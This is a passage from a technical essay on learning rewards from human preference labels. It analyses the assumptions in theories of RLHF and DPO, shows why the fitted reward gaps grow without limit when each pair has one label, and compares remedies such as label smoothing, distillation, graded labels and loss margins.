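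The margin condition is also hard to satisfy for open-ended text. It applies to every alternative to the best response, and one alternative is the same response with a word changed. People would split about evenly between the two on nearly every prompt, which violates the condition even though the reworded version would be almost as good. The condition suits problems with a short list of distinct options.

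Luo and colleagues cite the InstructGPT data as an example of high consensus, although the contractors who labelled it agreed only about 73 per cent of the time. They also say their condition can be checked using estimated preference probabilities, but this would take several labels per pair, which most preference datasets don't have.

### Why the noiseless limit needs infinite rewards

Luo and colleagues describe an α of 1 as the noiseless case. If c stays fixed while α approaches 1, the permitted share of prompts with p below any value less than 1 shrinks to zero, so everyone must prefer the best response on every prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such unanimous preferences imply infinite reward gaps. But the same paper assumes finite rewards, and its bound on the squared error depends on that assumption.

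The margin and boundedness assumptions start to conflict before α reaches 1. Suppose the largest reward gap is 2. Then no preference probability p exceeds 0.88, so p is within 0.381 of one half for every prompt. The margin condition can hold only if c × 0.381^(α/(1−α)) is at least 1. At an α of 0.9, c must be at least about 5,900. At an α of 0.99, it must exceed 10⁴¹. The paper calls c a universal constant, but with bounded rewards it depends heavily on α.

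A constant of 5,900 does less damage than its size suggests. If you follow the proof through, c enters the bound on regret raised to the power 2(1−α)/(3−2α), which is 1/6 when α is 0.9. It therefore multiplies the bound by about 4, and by less after the proof's conversion from probabilities to reward gaps. (The paper's own formula has c reducing the bound, which doesn't match its derivation.)

The best exponent doesn't require certainty, either. Suppose the best response's reward exceeds every alternative's by at least h on every prompt. Choosing a response whose reward is Δ below the best requires a squared error of at least Δ²/2 on that prompt. Since Δ is at least h, the regret is at most 2/h times the squared error. With h at 1, which corresponds to 73 per cent agreement, a squared error of 0.01 gives a regret of at most 0.02. Rewards can therefore be finite and preferences only moderately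 clear. The conflict comes from describing clear preferences with a power of t and a fixed constant, and assuming a minimum lead instead would avoid it.

Luo and colleagues illustrate their margin condition with an example that violates their boundedness assumption. There are two responses, and p is uniformly distributed across prompts between 1/2 and 1, which satisfies the margin condition with α = 1/2 and c = 2. Because p can be arbitrarily close to 1, the gaps have no upper limit. Only 2 per cent of prompts have a gap above 4.6, and about one in 11,000 has a gap above 10, but a bound that depends on the largest gap gives no guarantee in this case.

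### What the simulations tested

In the main simulations, a prompt is a list of ten numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and every prompt has the same two responses. Their rewards are 2 sin(z) and −2 sin(z), where z depends on the prompt. The reward gap is therefore at most 4, and p is at most 0.982. An experiment in the appendix uses a more irregular function with gaps of up to about 8, which raises the maximum p to about 0.9997.

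To study label quality, Luo and colleagues replaced the preference probabilities of 10 to 80 per cent of the training examples with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. They then trained a small network on 16,384 comparisons and tested it on clean data. Regret increased with the share of corrupted examples.

This shows that nearly random labels make rewards harder to learn, but it doesn't test the margin condition, because the true rewards, and therefore the best responses' leads, were the same at every noise level. Corruption changed only how informative the labels were. With 80 per cent of examples corrupted, even the clearest prompts had an average preference probability of about 0.6 in the training data. The order was still correct on average, so the better response could have been identified with unlimited labels of this kind.

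The simulated rewards could not have had an α above 0.5, and at 0.5 the theorem's exponent is no better than the simple argument's. The rewards change smoothly from prompt to prompt, and each response is better in some regions, so the gap between their rewards passes through zero at the boundaries. Because the prompts fill the space evenly, the share with a gap below t shrinks only in proportion to t. A larger α would require almost no prompts near those boundaries.

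Other simulations varied the network's width from 4 to 4,096 units and its depth from 3 to 13 layers. As the networks grew, regret fell and then rose, but it stayed close to its minimum across a broad range of sizes. In the theory, the recommended number of parameters grows roughly as the square root of the number of comparisons, so the labels eventually outnumber the parameters. Language models usually have more parameters than labels and can fit labels that a smaller network would average out as noise.

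### What a large gap costs to measure

Boundedness matters because the curvature (second derivative) of the logistic loss depends on the preference probability p. The curvature is p(1 − p), so the loss is strongly curved where people are divided and almost flat where they agree. If people split evenly and a reward model's gap is too large by 1, the average loss rises by 0.12. If p is 0.99, the same error raises the loss by only 0.004, which makes it hard to detect from the data.

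A standard calculation gives the precision of an estimated gap. The observed frequency of n labels has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Converting a small change in p into a change in the gap multiplies it by 1/(p(1 − p)), so the gap has a standard error of

1/√(n × p(1 − p)).

The table compares this with how easily five labels identify the response that most people prefer.

| Preference probability | Reward gap | Standard error of the gap from 100 labels | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 | Chance that a majority of five is wrong |
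|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 417 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 1,111 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 10,101 | 0.001% |

As labels agree more often, it becomes easier to learn which response is preferred but harder to estimate the size of the reward gap. For 100 labels at a p of 0.99, the standard error of 1.0 understates the uncertainty in the gap, because all 100 labels agree 37 per cent of the time and the estimated gap is then infinite.

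Theoretical bounds usually divide by the smallest curvature at any gap below the ceiling. Luo and colleagues' bound on the squared error contains such a constant. This division multiplies the bound by about 10 if the ceiling on gaps is 2, by about 150 if it is 5, and by about 22,000 if it is 10. One pair with a gap of 10 therefore weakens the guarantee for the entire dataset, even if people are closely divided on every other pair.

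The paper's definition also understates the problem. It takes the smallest curvature over gaps up to the largest reward, which is 2 in the main simulations. But two responses with rewards of 2 and −2 have a gap of 4, so the factor should be 57 instead of 10. The proof also requires the estimated gaps to stay below the bound, because it evaluates the curvature at a point between the estimated and true gaps. The theory limits each network weight to between −1 and 1, but a deep network can still produce very large rewards.

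The same factor appears in a comparison of RLHF and DPO by Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features and that the list of weights has a length of at most F, which limits every gap to 2F. Their bound for RLHF is proportional to

(1/S) × √(d/n), where S = 1/(2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F)).

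Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. S equals the curvature at a gap of 2F. The step that introduces it comes from a 2023 analysis of RLHF by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. The paper's summary of results omits S, and its discussion compares the methods by sample size, number of parameters and β. Those comparisons hold only if the upper bound on gaps stays fixed.

Nika and colleagues also restrict true rewards to between 0 and 1, so their theory doesn't cover pairs with a preference probability above 0.73. According to the measurements described earlier, this excludes ordinary majorities as well as nearly deterministic preferences. Rescaling the rewards to allow larger gaps would reintroduce the exponential factor. The appendix contains similar factors for DPO, at least in the version for sequences of decisions, where two of them are multiplied together.

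Yang and colleagues, whose benchmark results for DPO and IPO appeared above, also prove that a constrained relative of DPO matches a constrained form of RLHF under certain conditions. They want developers to be able to use the training loss to check how close a policy is to the best one available. They therefore assume "non-degenerate preferences", meaning that the curvature is above zero for every pair at the best policy. If the loss exceeds its optimum by ε and the smallest curvature is κ, the typical error in the log-probability gap is at most proportional to √(ε/κ).

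The next table shows how the ceiling affects both results. The third column gives the number of comparisons needed to keep the RLHF bound unchanged, relative to the number needed when the ceiling is close to zero. The last column gives √(ε/κ) for an excess loss of 0.01.

| Largest gap | Highest preference probability | Comparisons needed | √(ε/κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 6 times as many | 0.3 |
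| 5 | 0.993 | 1,400 times as many | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 30 million times as many | 15 |

Yang and colleagues assume that κ, the smallest curvature among the N pairs, is above zero. They call this assumption mild and correctly note that it holds automatically for smooth models with bounded parameters. They need it only for the check based on the training loss, not for their main equivalence result. But κ can be above zero and still be too small for the check to be useful. If the bounds on the parameters allow gaps of 50, κ can be as small as about 2 × 10⁻²². They also describe the check as independent of N, but adding pairs can lower κ and can never raise it.

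### Bounded people and bounded models

These theories assume that reward gaps are bounded, which implies that some minority always prefers the other response. This is plausible for most pairs, since a gap of 10 would mean that only one person in 22,000 disagrees. The theories also bound the fitted gaps, so they leave out how those gaps can grow without limit when each pair has a single label.

In one result, Nika and colleagues train the reward model by gradient descent and scale down the weight vector whenever its length exceeds F. Suppose the training data contain one pair with one label, and the two responses' features are as far apart as the theory permits. The reward gap between the responses then grows until it reaches its maximum of 2F. The fitted probability that the labeled winner is preferred is 0.88 when F is 1 and 0.993 when F is 2.5. The label is the same in both cases, so the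 difference comes entirely from the developer's choice of F.

A guarantee can still hold if enough other pairs with the same features have conflicting labels, because the conflicts keep the fitted gaps below the ceiling. These theories therefore assume that the comparisons cover the features well. Luo and colleagues require every prompt to have the same finite set of responses and the comparisons to link those responses well. In one of their examples with four responses, developers compare A with B and B with C many times, but C with D only once. One factor in the bound on the squared error then grows in proportion to the number of comparisons and outweighs the decrease in the other terms, even though the excess loss stays under control.

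Single labels cause problems for a different assumption, which Yang and colleagues' main result does need. They assume that the largest error in any pair's estimated preference probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the dataset grows. This is true when all N labels are for the same pair. If every pair has one label and the estimate is the observed frequency, the estimate for a pair that divides people evenly is off by 0.5, however many other pairs are labelled. A model that shares information between pairs could do better, but how much better depends on the model.

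Explicit ceilings also affect guarantees about training time. Nika and colleagues state in their main text that each step of reward model training removes about 1/n of the remaining excess. The appendix multiplies this fraction by a constant, which is at most about four billionths with gaps of up to 5. Actual training is far faster than this worst case, but the constant is small for the same reason that large gaps grow slowly in practice.

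### When the order is enough

A defender of these theories can reply that the exponential factor hardly matters, because a policy that picks the top response doesn't need to know how far ahead it is. Such a policy has zero regret even if the true gap is 5 and the estimate is 50. Methods such as best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, also use only the order. The order is also easiest to learn for the pairs with the lowest curvature.

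The factor also comes partly from how the proofs work. At p = 0.99, the loss is nearly flat, but the labels are also much less noisy than at p = 0.5. The standard error accounts for both, so the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). The RLHF bound combines the lowest curvature with the noise of an evenly divided population, which squares the factor. Nika and colleagues don't show that the factor is unavoidable, because their lower bound on regret doesn't contain it. With a ceiling of 5, the upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of about 150, apart from other constants.

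The strongest support for relying on order comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They ask how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed a budget K. In their model, the rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each prompt makes a random fraction q of the responses relevant. No policy can gain more than

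s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2qM))).

The limit is the same for labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and for noiseless labels, where the response with the higher reward always wins. A noiseless label is the same for a reward gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 10, so it shows which response has the higher reward but not by how much. Yet Aouad and colleagues prove that noiseless labels are enough to come within a constant factor of the limit.

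Their method produces a complete ranking of a fixed set of responses by comparing every pair. For a new prompt, the policy draws a random group of relevant responses from that set and returns the highest-ranked one, without ever using the size of a reward gap. Choosing the best of eight responses uses at most log 8, or 2.1, of the KL budget. It gains 1.4 standard deviations of reward on average, against a theoretical limit of 2.0 for that budget.

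This model replaces boundedness with the assumption that rewards are normally distributed, so they have no ceiling, but very high rewards are very rare. With Bradley-Terry labels, the exponential factor reappears in the proof, but it grows more slowly than any power of the number of responses, so enough data overcomes it. However, if the noise in the labels is on the same scale as the spread of rewards, the proof's bound on the reward lost to ranking errors falls below one standard deviation only with about 10³⁵ responses.

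The experiments by Aouad and colleagues are more encouraging. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, with one label per pair. In the noiseless version, the response it scored higher always won. In the noisy version, they drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6 per cent of them. The higher-scored response therefore had a preference probability of only about 0.66 on average, and the noiseless labels recorded all these mild preferences as certain.

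After training each small reward model for one pass over the data, the researchers used it to select responses to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward it reached at any strength of selection. This peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the dataset size, for both noiseless and noisy labels. For the smallest model and best-of-N selection, the formula explained 99 per cent of the variation between dataset sizes with noiseless labels and 95 per cent with noisy ones. Reward models can therefore keep improving with more data even when the labels contain no direct information about the strength of a preference. These percentages measure how well the formula fits, not which labels led to higher rewards.

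### When the size matters

The size of a reward gap affects a policy trained with a KL penalty. RLHF raises the log-odds of A over B by the gap divided by β, so an error of 1 in the gap becomes an error of 10 in the log-odds when β is 0.1.

Such an error is often harmless if nearly everyone really prefers A. At a p of 0.99 and a β of 0.1, the correct increase in the log-odds is 46. A policy that raises them by 36 or 56 instead will still choose A almost every time, unless the reference policy overwhelmingly favoured B. Precision therefore often matters least for the gaps that are hardest to measure. Theoretical bounds that require accurate rewards everywhere overstate the harm from errors on these pairs.

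The damage is greater when a model learns a large gap for a pair on which people are divided. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer A on a factual question and 60 per cent prefer A on a question of taste. Each question has two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and β is 1. The best policy then gives A 99 per cent of the time on the factual question and 60 per cent on the question of taste.

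Suppose each question has one label, which favours A, and the reward model learns a gap of 3 for both questions. The order is correct, so a policy that picks the top response has no regret. The KL-penalised policy gives A 95 per cent of the time on both questions. Its shortfall from the best achievable objective value is β times its KL divergence from the best policy, which is 0.04 on the factual question and 0.34 on the question of taste. Leaving the reference policy unchanged on the question of taste would have given a shortfall of only 0.02.

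By this measure, training on a correct label made the policy worse on the question of taste than no training. The regret that Luo and colleagues study doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on the reward of the top-scoring response. This matters to a developer who wants the policy to preserve some variety where people disagree, though it may not matter to one who values the KL penalty only as protection against errors in the reward model.

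Aouad and colleagues also tested a selection method that uses the size of rewards, reweighting responses as the best KL-penalised policy does. Its peak reward followed the same formula almost as closely as best-of-N's did. But they found each peak by trying many strengths and measuring the true reward, which corrects for any exaggeration that affects all the gaps equally. A developer with a reliable measure of true reward can do something similar by adjusting β. In the example, a learned gap of 3 would need a β of 0.65 to produce the right policy on the factual question and 7.4 on the question of taste, but a training run normally has only one β.

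## Training methods that keep the reward gap finite

Developers can change the reward gap that training aims for instead of adjusting β for the whole dataset. The differences between the methods for doing this are easiest to see for a pair with a single label. Let h again be the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so the implicit reward gap is βh.

| Method | Best-fitting h for one label | Example at β = 0.1 | Where the number comes from |
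|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | infinite | nowhere |
| Label smoothing at rate ε | logit(1 − ε)/β | 22 if ε is 0.1 | the developer's setting |
| Pessimistic DPO with setting a | log(a − 1)/β | 22 if a is 10 | the developer's setting |
| Distillation | reward model's gap/β | 13 if the gap is 1.3 | a separate reward model |
| Graded labels | logit(graded probability)/β | 10 if the probability is 0.73 | scores or votes, and an assumed scale |
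| Loss margin | infinite | infinite | nowhere |

Distillation and graded labels use some information about each pair to set its target, while label smoothing and pessimistic DPO give the same target to every pair with one label.

### Label smoothing and a loss that resembles it

Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong. For DPO, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh).

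*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits this version, conservative DPO, to Mitchell in 2023. The loss is the same as if a fraction 1 − ε of annotators had chosen A and the rest B, so it is lowest where βh equals logit(1 − ε). When β and the smoothing rate ε are both 0.1, this gives a target for h of about 22, compared with 5 for IPO at the same β.

Smoothing also shrinks reward gaps that the data support. If annotators prefer the response with some feature in 90 per cent of similar pairs, smoothing at a rate of 0.1 lowers that share to 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and the best-fitting reward gap from 2.2 to 1.5. At 99 per cent agreement, the gap falls from 4.6 to 2.1.

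Smoothing also doesn't correct annotators' mistakes. *ROPO* (2024) proves that when annotators flip labels at random, the minimum of the smoothed loss generally moves from where it would be with clean labels. Flips at a rate of 0.2 and smoothing at 0.1 together act like an error rate of 0.26. A unanimous preference then gets a reward gap of only 1.0, though the order is still correct.

A different loss, robust DPO, does correct for random flips on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

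loss = [(1 − ε) × L(A over B) − ε × L(B over A)]/(1 − 2ε),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss for the label in brackets. The minus sign makes a runaway gap worse. With d for the reward gap βh, the loss for one label favouring A simplifies to

log(1 + e^(−d)) − εd/(1 − 2ε),

which falls without limit as d grows. In the earlier calculation for a single adjustable gap, 10,000 units of training time produced a gap of 9.2. With robust DPO and an ε of 0.1, the gap would be about 1,250. The two losses are also easy to confuse, because *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the smoothed loss, with a plus sign, under the name robust DPO.

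### Estimating which labels are wrong

Some newer methods replace the fixed error rate with an estimate for each label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives every pair its own flip probability, and a pair with a flip probability of 0.5 has no effect on training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training whether each label is correct, flipped or really a tie.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is. Let η be the probability that an annotator's label is correct, and let q be the model's current probability that the labelled winner really is better. The probability that this label is correct is then

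w = qη/(qη + (1 − q)(1 − η)).

The policy trains on w as a soft label, and η moves towards the average w of that annotator's labels.

This doesn't give an individual label a finite target. Taking logits shows that the target gap is always the current gap plus logit(η). If η is 0.9, the target starts at 2.2, but it has moved to 4.4 by the time the gap reaches 2.2. Cao and colleagues describe the loss as similar to label smoothing early in training and to ordinary preference training once the model's preference matches the label. They also write that training reverses direction on labels the model has come to rate as unreliable. By their formula, however, the push weakens but does not reverse as long as η is above one half.

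The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 percentage points. It may well limit the damage from careless annotators, but that is a different problem from correct labels that no finite reward gap can fit exactly.

### Graded labels

If a dataset records how much better one response is, a developer can turn that difference into a soft label. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) sets the target probability to σ(γm), where m is the difference between the two responses' quality scores and γ is a scaling factor. The best-fitting h is therefore γm/β. If γ is 0.5 and the scores differ by 2, the target reward gap is 1.0, which corresponds to 73 per cent agreement.

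Two responses with equal scores get a target of zero. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found equal scores in about 17 per cent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses.

The scores don't directly measure a preference probability. Kim and colleagues chose γ by validation accuracy, which measures whether the model ranks responses correctly, not whether 73 per cent of people would really choose the winner. The method can therefore learn that one preference is stronger than another without learning how many people hold each one.

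They compared it with DPO on UltraFeedback and on a dataset of Reddit answers with users' votes. The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades.

| Gemma model and training data | Before preference training | DPO | Margin matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
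| 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Graded labels helped most on the Reddit data, where DPO made the larger model worse than it had been before training. The researchers had sampled the Reddit pairs evenly across score differences, so many of them recorded weak preferences that DPO treated as certain. A finite target for the reward gap may not be enough by itself, because IPO, which uses the same target for every pair, scored only 6.50 with the 7B model on UltraFeedback.

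*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that conservative DPO, which trains on soft labels, can fit the preference data accurately and still make a low-reward output the most likely one. The paper's alternative scales each update by how decisive the soft label is, so a label of 0.95 has nearly its full effect and a label of 0.55 has very little. This slows the growth of the gap on weak preferences but doesn't give it a finite limit.

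### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues take the target from a separate reward model, in three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the preference data.
2. Use it to score both responses in every pair, once, before policy training begins.
3. Train the policy to minimise (r(A) − r(B) − βh)².

The last step doesn't use the label, so a developer can add as many unlabelled pairs as they like. This step is almost as simple as DPO, since the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible prompt and response, and the rewards are finite, the best policy is the one RLHF would reach with the same reward model. The proof doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to hold.

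Distillation still depends on a reward model trained on the same single labels. At a β of 0.1, a reward gap of 1.3 gives a target h of 13, but if the developer trains the reward model until the gap is 10, the target becomes 100. However, the developer can control the reward model and the policy separately, as in RLHF.

### Pessimistic versions

Any one reward model could be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also train policies against a set of them. The ideal policy maximizes improvement over the reference policy minus the usual KL penalty, where the improvement is measured by the reward model that scores it lowest. If three reward models put A ahead of B by 1, 2 and 4, this pessimistic policy uses the gap of 1, so h is 10 at a β of 0.1.

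This is provably equivalent to finding the best policy for each reward model and choosing the one with the smallest KL(π_ref, π). The equivalence requires that the set of reward models also contain the averages of its members. For example, if two reward models rank A and B in opposite orders by equal amounts, the safest choice is the reference policy, which is not the best policy for either model.

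In practice, they minimise

a × (smallest distillation loss in the set) + β × KL(π_ref, π).

This KL divergence reverses the arguments of the usual penalty, so it averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's. The two differ greatly when the new policy stops producing a response. If responses A and B each start at 50 per cent and the new policy never produces B, the usual penalty, KL(π, π_ref), is only 0.69, while KL(π_ref, π) is infinite.

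Pessimistic DPO adds the same penalty to the ordinary DPO loss and needs no reward model. For a single pair, Fisch and colleagues approximate the penalty by −log π(A) − log π(B), apart from a constant. Now hold A's probability fixed and lower log π(B). The DPO part of the loss falls at a rate of aβσ(−βh), and the penalty rises at a rate of β. They balance where σ(−βh) = 1/a, which gives

h = log(a − 1)/β.

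The fitted preference probability is then 1 − 1/a, the same as with label smoothing at a rate of 1/a. If a is below 2, the target reward gap is negative and favours the rejected response. Unlike label smoothing, the penalty also rises when the preferred response A becomes less likely, so it directly opposes likelihood displacement.

In the experiments, the ratio β/a rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, which would lower the target h from 69 to 22 at a β of 0.1. Pessimistic DPO also avoids IPO's odd response to extra evidence. In small simulations, adding the comparison implied by a chain of preferences barely changed its result.

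### Tests on summaries and helpfulness

In the summarisation experiments described earlier, Fisch and colleagues varied how often the longer summary won in each set of 30,000 training pairs. They labelled the pairs with a reward model they had trained on human judgements. This model preferred the longer summary in 61 per cent of all available pairs. They also used it to score the finished policies, which were trained from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model.

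Distillation beat DPO and IPO when longer summaries won half the time or less, and in those conditions a pessimistic ensemble of five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60 per cent of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimistic DPO also has a finite target but showed no advantage over distillation, so the gains from distillation must come at least partly from the reward model.

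The researchers designed the ensemble knowing that length was the problem. They trained its five members on subsets in which the longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 or 80 per cent of the time. When the policy's training data favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one trained on data that favoured long ones. An ensemble made from different stages of a single reward model's training brought no gain. Nath and colleagues object that the need to construct such ensembles carefully limits their practical use.

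Fisch and colleagues also trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness data without introducing a bias. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the responses. The remaining percentages are ties.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| Single-model distillation against the starting model | 65.6% | 33.3% |
| Ensemble against the starting model | 65.8% | 32.9% |
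| Single-model distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Ensemble against DPO | 49.7% | 46.9% |

Distillation from one reward model therefore tied with DPO, and the ensemble was at most slightly better.

### Smoothing labels during training

Zhu and colleagues proposed iterative data smoothing to stop rare comparisons from distorting a reward model. In each pass over the data, the developer updates the reward model and moves every label partway towards the model's current prediction. A label of 1 might become 0.9, then 0.85, and so on until the label and the prediction meet.

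An example with three responses shows why softening labels during training can work. One pair is compared a thousand times and another only once. Suppose all fitted rewards start at zero, and labels change ten times as fast as a single comparison can change a reward. The thousand comparisons together bring their pair's reward gap to 0.97, close to its true value of 1. The label from the single comparison softens before it can change the rewards much. Even if the best response lost that comparison, it ends up 0.4 ahead of the response that beat it, instead of infinitely far behind.

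For one isolated label, the final gap depends on how fast the gap changes relative to the label. It is 1.6 if the gap changes ten times as fast and 5.2 if it changes a thousand times as fast. Weight decay produces the same two gaps at strengths of 0.1 and 0.001. Zhu and colleagues report better reward models in toy problems and neural networks, but the gap on a pair with one label still depends on the developer's settings.

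### Ties and extra votes

Letting annotators declare a tie provides some of the missing information. Chen and colleagues built two versions of DPO on older statistical models that include ties. In one, the Rao-Kupper model, the probability that A clearly beats B is σ(d − α), where α is a threshold below which people struggle to see a difference. They set α to log 3 (about 1.1), so that two equally good responses tie half the time.

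Under this model, the best-fitting gap is still infinite for a pair with a single clear win, and zero for a pair with a single tie. The model helps when a pair has both clear wins and ties. For example, nine clear wins and one tie give a gap of 3.3, whereas discarding the tie would make the gap infinite.

In translation experiments from 2024, each source sentence had 32 candidate translations. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as wins for the slightly better translation reduced performance but kept the policy closer to the reference policy. Versions of DPO that model ties explicitly could use the same pairs without losing performance.

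Collecting more labels per pair is the most direct remedy, because it measures the preference probability instead of assuming one. It doesn't guarantee a finite gap, however. At a preference probability of 0.9, five annotators all agree 59 per cent of the time. A simple correction is to add one imaginary vote for each response before computing the logit:

| Unanimous labels | Share after adding two votes | Reward gap | Target h at β = 0.1 |
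|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 299 | 0.997 | 5.7 | 57 |

This works like label smoothing with a rate that falls as evidence accumulates. The number of imaginary votes is still an assumption, but it matters less with every real vote.

Extra labels for each pair cost money that could pay for more pairs. In experiments on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping every annotator's vote made reward models less overconfident but no more accurate. The expense is easier to justify if the size of the reward gap will affect the policy.

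### Loss margins push the other way

A loss margin changes the loss for a pair to

−log σ(d − m),

where d is the reward gap and m is the margin. It is easy to mistake m for a target, but the loss keeps falling after d passes m. If a pair has one label, a margin of 1 reduces the training time needed to reach a gap of 5 from 152 units to 59. If 90 per cent of a pair's labels favour A, the same margin raises the best-fitting gap from 2.2 to 3.1, which corresponds to 96 per cent agreement.

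A score difference of 2 gives a target reward gap of 2 when it is used as a graded label (with γ = 1), but when it is used as a loss margin, it pushes the gap past 2 with no upper limit.

Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a low training loss guarantees a correct ranking only if training uses a margin. Some pairs of responses are so similar that the model cannot score them far apart, whatever its parameters. A model that gives both responses the same score then has almost the lowest possible loss, even though it has not ranked them. A margin penalises small gaps between scores.

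Their own results limit what a margin can do. If a model can scale up its scores freely, it can satisfy any fixed margin by multiplying all its gaps, which is how gaps run away on separable data in the first place. If its gaps can't exceed K, a margin above K leaves a term in the guarantee of at least

log(1 + e^(m − K))/log(1 + e^m).

When K is 2 and m is 5, this term is 0.61, so the guarantee allows a ranking error of 61 per cent even for a model that ranks every pair correctly. For nearly identical responses, the case that motivated the margin, K is close to 0 and the term is close to 1, so the margin doesn't restore the guarantee.

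Mohri and Zhong propose making the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between two responses. On 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, ordinary DPO reached a reward gap of about 1.7, and their method reached about 6.3. They count this as a success because the loss fell almost to zero. But people should be close to evenly divided between two responses that mean the same thing, and a gap of 6.3 implies that 99.8 per cent prefer one of them.

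Their method ranked responses better than DPO on real data. On the most ambiguous fifth of the UltraFeedback test pairs, its accuracy was 70 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for DPO. However, how much two responses differ in meaning is a poor guide to whether annotators will agree on which is better. For example, a refusal and a compliant answer differ greatly in meaning but can still split annotators evenly.

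Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, get margins by having annotators judge which of two labelled pairs shows the stronger preference. The model's current reward gap on the weaker pair becomes the loss margin for the stronger one. These gaps can grow without limit, so the margins can too, and the researchers found that the loss could explode during training. They fixed this by capping the margins and computing them from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

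They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 11.7% |
| DPO with a fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 11.7% |
| DPO with margins from score differences | 71.9% | 12.4% |
| DPO with margins from comparisons of randomly paired preferences | 71.1% | 14.2% |

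Only the margins that varied with the strength of the preference helped; the fixed margin changed neither result. Chittepu and colleagues derived the comparisons in this table from UltraFeedback's scores. When GPT-4.1 compared 5,000 preferences instead, its choices matched the ordering by score 75 per cent of the time, and the method again had the highest win rate. Information about relative strength is therefore useful even when the loss doesn't turn it into a finite target.

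### Current recipes and short runs

Recipes published in 2025 and 2026 use some of these remedies. Mistral trains Ministral 3 on soft labels from a reward model. If those labels are probabilities computed from a reward gap, the target is the same as in distillation, but the loss is logistic instead of squared. Command A's reward models are trained with a label of 0.999 on the best pairs, which amounts to label smoothing at a rate of 0.001 and is too little to limit the reward gap in a short training run.

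Apertus 1.5 instead applies DPO to pairs of responses whose scores differ widely. Chen and colleagues quote similar advice from 2024, when the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar quality and the Qwen2 team paired the responses that its reward model scored highest and lowest. Selecting pairs this way still leaves the best-fitting reward gap infinite, but it makes a large gap less likely to be wrong.

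Plain DPO can do as well as the alternatives when training is short, because training ends before the policy gets near any of the targets. In the calculation for a single gap, after 2.7 units of training time the gap is 1.0 with DPO and 0.8 with label smoothing at a rate of 0.1. After 152 units, the gaps are 5.0 and 2.2.

Results were closest on data without an obvious bias. For example, DPO tied with distillation on helpfulness, and the 2B Gemma models had nearly equal scores on UltraFeedback. DPO fell clearly behind on Reddit votes that included many weak preferences, and on summaries whose labels favoured the wrong length. The summarisation policies also trained for the equivalent of about five passes over the 30,000 pairs, which gave DPO more time to fit the misleading labels.
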